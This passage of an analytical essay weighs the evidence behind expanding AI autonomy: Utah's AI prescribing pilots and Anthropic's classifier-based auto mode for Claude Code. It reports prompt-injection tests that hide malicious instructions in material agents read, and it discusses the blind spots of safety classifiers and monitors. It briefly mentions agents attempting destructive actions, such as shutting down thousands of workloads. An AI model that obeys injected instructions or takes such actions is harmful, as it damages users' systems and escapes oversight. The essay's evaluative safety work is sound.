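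Restarting the test for each new version gives a team more chances to pass by luck. If a team submits ten bad versions, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is up to 40%. The team can keep the total chance of a false pass below 5% by requiring an e-value of 40 for the first version, 80 for the second, 160 for the third and so on. Each doubling adds about 75 reviews on average for a class with a 1% error rate. This matters most when a team keeps revising an agent until it passes, and less when a vendor releases updates for its own reasons.

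The shop may not know that a version has changed, as with the vendor's changes to Claude Code described earlier. Monthly bets protect against this too, because each one starts from a dollar whether or not anyone announced an update.

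## What evidence have actual expansions rested on?

In 2026, Utah let two companies' AI systems prescribe medicine under physician review that loosens in stages. The same year, Anthropic replaced the user with a classifier as the default check on Claude Code's actions. Utah's contracts and Anthropic's announcement are public, so readers can work out which conclusions their numbers support.

### Doctronic's three phases

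Doctronic is a health company whose AI renews prescriptions, mostly for chronic conditions. A patient uploads a photo of the pill bottle. The AI looks up the latest version of the prescription and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent lab tests. If the case fits clinical guidelines, the AI sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. The AI is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

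Accounts of the review phases differ. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, has physicians checking the first 250 renewals in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company samples 10% of cases. The signed contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), counts patients and doesn't mention drug classes in its phases:

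| Phase | Cases that physicians review | When | Upper bound on the error rate if they find no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Every decision for the first 250 patients | Before the renewal goes to the pharmacy | 1.2% |
| Two | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards | 0.3% |
| Three | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards | Depends on the volume |

The bounds use the rule of three and treat each patient as one independent decision. They are a little too low for renewals alone, because the AI has recommended renewal in only 72% of cases. At that rate, 250 patients would give 180 renewals and a bound of 1.7%, and 1,000 patients would give 720 renewals and a bound of 0.4%.

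It matters a lot whether the requirement is 250 patients in total or 250 renewals per drug class. The list of permitted drugs has 192 entries, ranging from vitamin D to blood thinners, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), so 250 patients would average little more than one per drug. If one request in 200 is for a particular blood thinner, there is a 29% chance that none of the first 250 patients asks for it. The contract sorts the drugs into at least nine classes, so 250 renewals per class would mean at least 2,250 reviews before the AI acted alone. A clean record would then support "below 1.2%" for each class separately.

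Still, the contract gets something important right by keeping physicians' verdicts in phase two. For 1,000 patients, the AI acts without prior approval, but physicians still judge everything it does, including its decisions not to renew. Pharmacists can also see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it back to a physician. The shop's manager, by contrast, would lose the approval step and the verdicts on the same day.

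But the contract sets no passing thresholds. It requires Doctronic to report how often physicians agree with the AI, without setting a minimum rate for the pilot to continue. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that the company must show safety in phase one before phase two starts, and that the state can end the pilot at any time. Without a threshold fixed in advance, though, officials have to decide what counts as safe after seeing the results.

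### What the first five months showed

Utah published results from its AI prescribing pilot in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, in the other 9% the physician wanted more information, such as a lab result. So the 9% isn't an error rate, though some of those recommendations might have turned out to be wrong.

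A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate. The second review could only raise the figure from 91%, because it covered only renewals that the first physician had questioned. If the two physicians were interchangeable and judged independently, each would question 9% of all renewals and both would question 3%. At least one would then question 15%, so both would accept only 85%.

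The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, also reports that physicians agree with the AI as often as with each other. As a rough check, under the same assumption two physicians would give the same answer in 88% of cases (both accept in 85% and both question in 3%), which is close to their 91% agreement with the AI. The claim is therefore plausible, but it would be more convincing if second physicians had also read a random share of the undisputed cases without seeing the first verdict.

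If the pilot followed its contract, phase one covers at most 250 patients. With one request each, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals. Physicians would have questioned 16 of these, including 5 that both physicians questioned. At 95% confidence, the true share of renewals that physicians question could be as high as 13%, and the share that both question could be as high as 6%. With fewer patients, both upper limits would be higher.

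The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who saw the AI's recommendation and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis and the AI didn't ask the right question, the physician would probably have approved the renewal too. An outside source such as the patient's health record could reveal that kind of error. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to these records, and the slides list improved record requirements among the changes since launch.

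The state has also begun an independent evaluation of the reported data, which is the right response to company-run reviews. The evaluators would need to check a random sample of accepted renewals as well as the disputed ones to measure what Doctronic's physicians miss.

Before the pilot, Doctronic's proposal to the state cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, although the top diagnosis matched in only 81%. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. Four mismatches in 500 would put the mismatch rate below about 1.8%, but only for urgent care and under the study's definition of a match. In the pilot, physicians questioned 9% of recommended renewals. The two figures measure different things, so the difference doesn't prove that the AI got worse, but the 99.2% was evidently a poor forecast of how physicians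 would judge renewals.

### Objections and the next expansion

In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot and complained that it had heard of the agreement only after launch. It objected on medical grounds that each renewal is a new clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, makes the same point and gives overdue lab work as an example. The results partly support this objection, since missing lab results were one reason physicians hesitated.

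The evidence on how much harm this would do is limited. In a status update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate" risk. A practitioner had to authorise every prescription during that time, so the absence of incidents is weak evidence about an AI acting alone. An outside test found weaknesses that a patient could deliberately exploit. The state judged that the safeguards would protect ordinary users, and it later removed one drug from the list.

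Physicians called 31% of the AI's escalations overly cautious, and Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more. That would further expand the AI's autonomy within the first expansion. Phase one provides good evidence for it, because physicians also judged the cases the AI escalated instead of renewing. The company can replay a looser setting on those records and count how many of the justified escalations it would have approved. However, 250 requests would produce only about 70 escalations, 22 of them overly cautious.

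A looser version would also make different decisions from the one physicians reviewed. The proposal includes plans for regular updates but no rule for repeating phase one after a change. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-law scholar cited by TechTarget, warns that once people have accepted a system, its vendor may change it a lot without facing the same scrutiny again, which she calls "scope creep." The company also hopes to add drugs such as injectable diabetes medicines.

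Phase three may produce too few reviews. After seven months the pilot was still in phase one. If that means it had not yet reached 250 patients, it was handling at most 36 new patients a month. At that pace, phase two would take more than two years, which is longer than the one-year contract even with its single extension of up to a year. A 10% sample at that volume would give physicians three or four cases a month. Volume will probably grow, but a minimum number of monthly reviews would guarantee useful evidence even if it doesn't. The contract calls the sampling "structured" and doesn't specify a random draw, so the company should also record how it picks the cases.

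### Nolla Health: a first prescription

Nolla Health's AI issues new prescriptions, so no clinician has already chosen the drug. The one-year pilot covers topical acne treatments (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

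If the first 100 prescriptions were all correct, the error rate could still be as high as 3%. Another 400 without an error would put it below 0.75%. These stages are less than half as long as Doctronic's, though the task sounds harder.

Shorter stages are defensible here because the AI can choose only from a short list. If the list had ten treatments, 500 patients would provide about 50 cases for each, compared with six or seven per drug in the first two phases of the Doctronic pilot. A poor choice of acne cream usually does less damage than a wrong heart medicine, so the state can also accept a higher error rate. The average error rate matters less for patients with an unusual reason to avoid a treatment. If one patient in 200 has such a reason, there is a 61% chance that the first 100 patients include none.

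The strength of the evidence from the weekly sample depends on its size and on how Nolla draws it. If Nolla checked twenty random cases a week, or 260 a quarter, and all were right, that would support an error rate below 1.2%. With five a week, the same result would support only a rate below 4.5%.

Nolla's pilot includes outside checking from the start. Its contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), provides for state-vetted auditors to receive de-identified patient data for statistical validation. In the Doctronic pilot, the state arranged outside checking only after the company's physicians had started producing results.

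Utah is also running more of these pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four companies, and the state's slides ask the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. If all 40 systems started with a 100-patient stage and each was wrong 3% of the time, about two would finish that stage without an error by luck. The state should therefore judge systems that finish without an error by their results on later patients.

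### The flagged sessions in Claude Code

Before changing the default in August, Anthropic asked whether auto mode is at least as safe as an average user who clicks through permission prompts. This comparison is sensible because, without the classifier, the prompts would realistically be reviewed by someone who approves 97% of them rather than by an attentive expert.

The evidence from real use comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage at the level of deleting rows from a production database, which holds the live data a service depends on. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm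 of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

Grading what the agent did is a real improvement on counting approvals, and the second scale keeps destructive actions that the user wanted out of the count. But these are shares of flagged sessions, and the decision depends on shares of all sessions. For each mode,

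$$P(\text{harm}) = \frac{P(\text{harm} \mid \text{flagged}) \times P(\text{flagged})}{P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{harm})}$$

Anthropic published only the first term on the right. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode and the pipeline flagged every harmful one:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode, same flag rate | Auto mode, three times the flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
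| Share with serious unrequested harm | 6.3% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Sessions with such harm | 63 | 24 | 72 |

Auto mode would be the more harmful mode per session if the pipeline flagged its sessions more than 2.6 times as often. That could happen because longer runs have more chances to trigger a flag, and Anthropic reports in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. The pipeline might also flag sessions in which the classifier stopped a dangerous command, which would lower the 2.4% without making auto mode safer. But a longer session also gets more done, so auto mode could do less harm per task even if it did more per session.

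Users' choice of mode is a separate source of bias, because auto mode was optional at the time and people don't choose between the modes at random. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same when his work affects other teams. Anthropic also recommends manual review for high-stakes production changes. Manual sessions may therefore contain more of the work in which an error can reach severity 7.

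Such a difference could produce the published figures even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose 60% of the flagged manual sessions and 20% of the flagged auto sessions involved production systems. Suppose also that, in both modes, serious unrequested harm occurred in 10.2% of production sessions and 0.45% of the others. The overall rates would then be

$$0.6 \times 10.2\% + 0.4 \times 0.45\% = 6.3\%$$

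$$0.2 \times 10.2\% + 0.8 \times 0.45\% = 2.4\%$$

These shares are invented, and the real pattern could be less extreme or even reversed. Anthropic could narrow the possibilities by comparing the modes within similar kinds of work and publishing the number of sessions and the flag rates. With 1,000 sessions in each mode, a gap between 63 and 24 flagged sessions would be far too large to be due to chance, but with 100 in each, a gap between 6 and 2 could be.

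### What the experiments add

The experiment with swapped commands avoids both problems, because the testers and the classifier judged the same 1,053 commands. It is the best evidence that the classifier stops a larger share of obviously dangerous commands than people do, and it raises the likelihood that at least part of the gap between the flagged sessions is real. But it can't measure how much harm occurs over whole sessions, where the agent may try other commands and users may watch more or less closely.

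After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo Research tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, a useful check that many vendor evaluations lack. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. So the improvement didn't come only from memorising known attacks.

Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, tested auto mode by hiding malicious instructions in material that the agent would read. It ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks switched off, the average success rate was still only 0.09%. The models resisted nearly all of these attacks without auto mode, so the test provides hardly any evidence of what auto mode adds. When Trajectory Labs ran the same attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol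 in Codex, the success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the test could show that this checker made a difference.

The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, so they may not be independent. If they were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.4%. If each scenario either always works or never does, there are only 72 observations, and up to 4% of such scenarios could still work. The attacks had also been optimised against an older Claude model, so attacks optimised against the newer models might succeed more often.

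Anthropic also describes three dangerous actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. One was an attempt to shut down about two thousand running workloads, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. These cases show that the classifier can prevent serious damage, but the list includes only actions it stopped, so any damage it failed to prevent would have to be found another way.

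### What a randomised rollout would have shown

Anthropic could have switched the default for a random half of the accounts on August 14 and for the rest six weeks later, instead of changing it on all three plans at once. Grading a random sample of all sessions in both groups would have avoided the bias from flags. Comparing accounts by the default they received, whichever mode the user then chose, would have avoided the bias from choice.

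The comparison would also have included users who never chose auto mode, the people a new default mostly affects. The May and June figures describe users who had opted in. The comparison would also have measured the combined effect of a better checker, longer runs and less attentive users, which no test of single commands can do.

Such a study would need many sessions. Suppose one manual session in 1,000 contains serious unrequested harm, and auto mode reduces this by the same ratio as among the flagged sessions, to 0.38 in 1,000. If everyone stayed with the default, Anthropic would have to grade about 28,000 sessions from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If instead 80% of the switched group and 30% of the other group used auto mode, it would need more than 100,000 per group. A model can grade that many, provided people check a random sample of its grades. Grading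 every flagged session and a random share of the rest, with the weights described earlier, would reduce the work.

Anthropic left enterprise and cloud customers on the old default at first, but they differ too much from subscribers on the other plans to serve as a good comparison group. Randomly choosing whom to delay within each plan would have given a much better comparison. A fair objection is that, if auto mode really is safer, the delayed group would have spent six more weeks under weaker protection, but Anthropic's staggered rollout already imposed a similar delay on some customers.

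### After the default changed

Some safeguards keep working after users stop approving actions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code automatically withdraws autonomy for that session and returns to manual approval. Auto mode also sets aside users' very broad allow-rules, such as those covering every Python command, so more actions reach the classifier. But both safeguards depend on the classifier, so neither would react to dangerous actions that it wrongly allows.

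The published measures of everyday use have the same limitation. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. Some of those denials surely were useful, but an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions when Anthropic's employees used it. At that rate, a session with 26 checked actions would have a 10% chance of a denial even if the agent never tried anything dangerous. The denial rate means little until someone checks how many denials were right, and even then it would not include the dangerous actions that the classifier allowed.

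Anthropic also reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. Some of that increase may come from enthusiastic teams adopting it first. The figure measures the benefit of removing prompts, not the error rate. Anthropic could estimate the error rate continuously by grading a random sample of auto mode sessions, as Pinterest does with content that passes automatically.

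On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans. It said it had used the earlier findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but that the published data covered only Claude Code. An agent in another app may send emails or edit shared documents, and a classifier's record on shell commands is weak evidence of how well it judges those actions. At Garner Health, where most engineers use auto mode in every session, the head of platform engineering has set it not to approve messages to other people.
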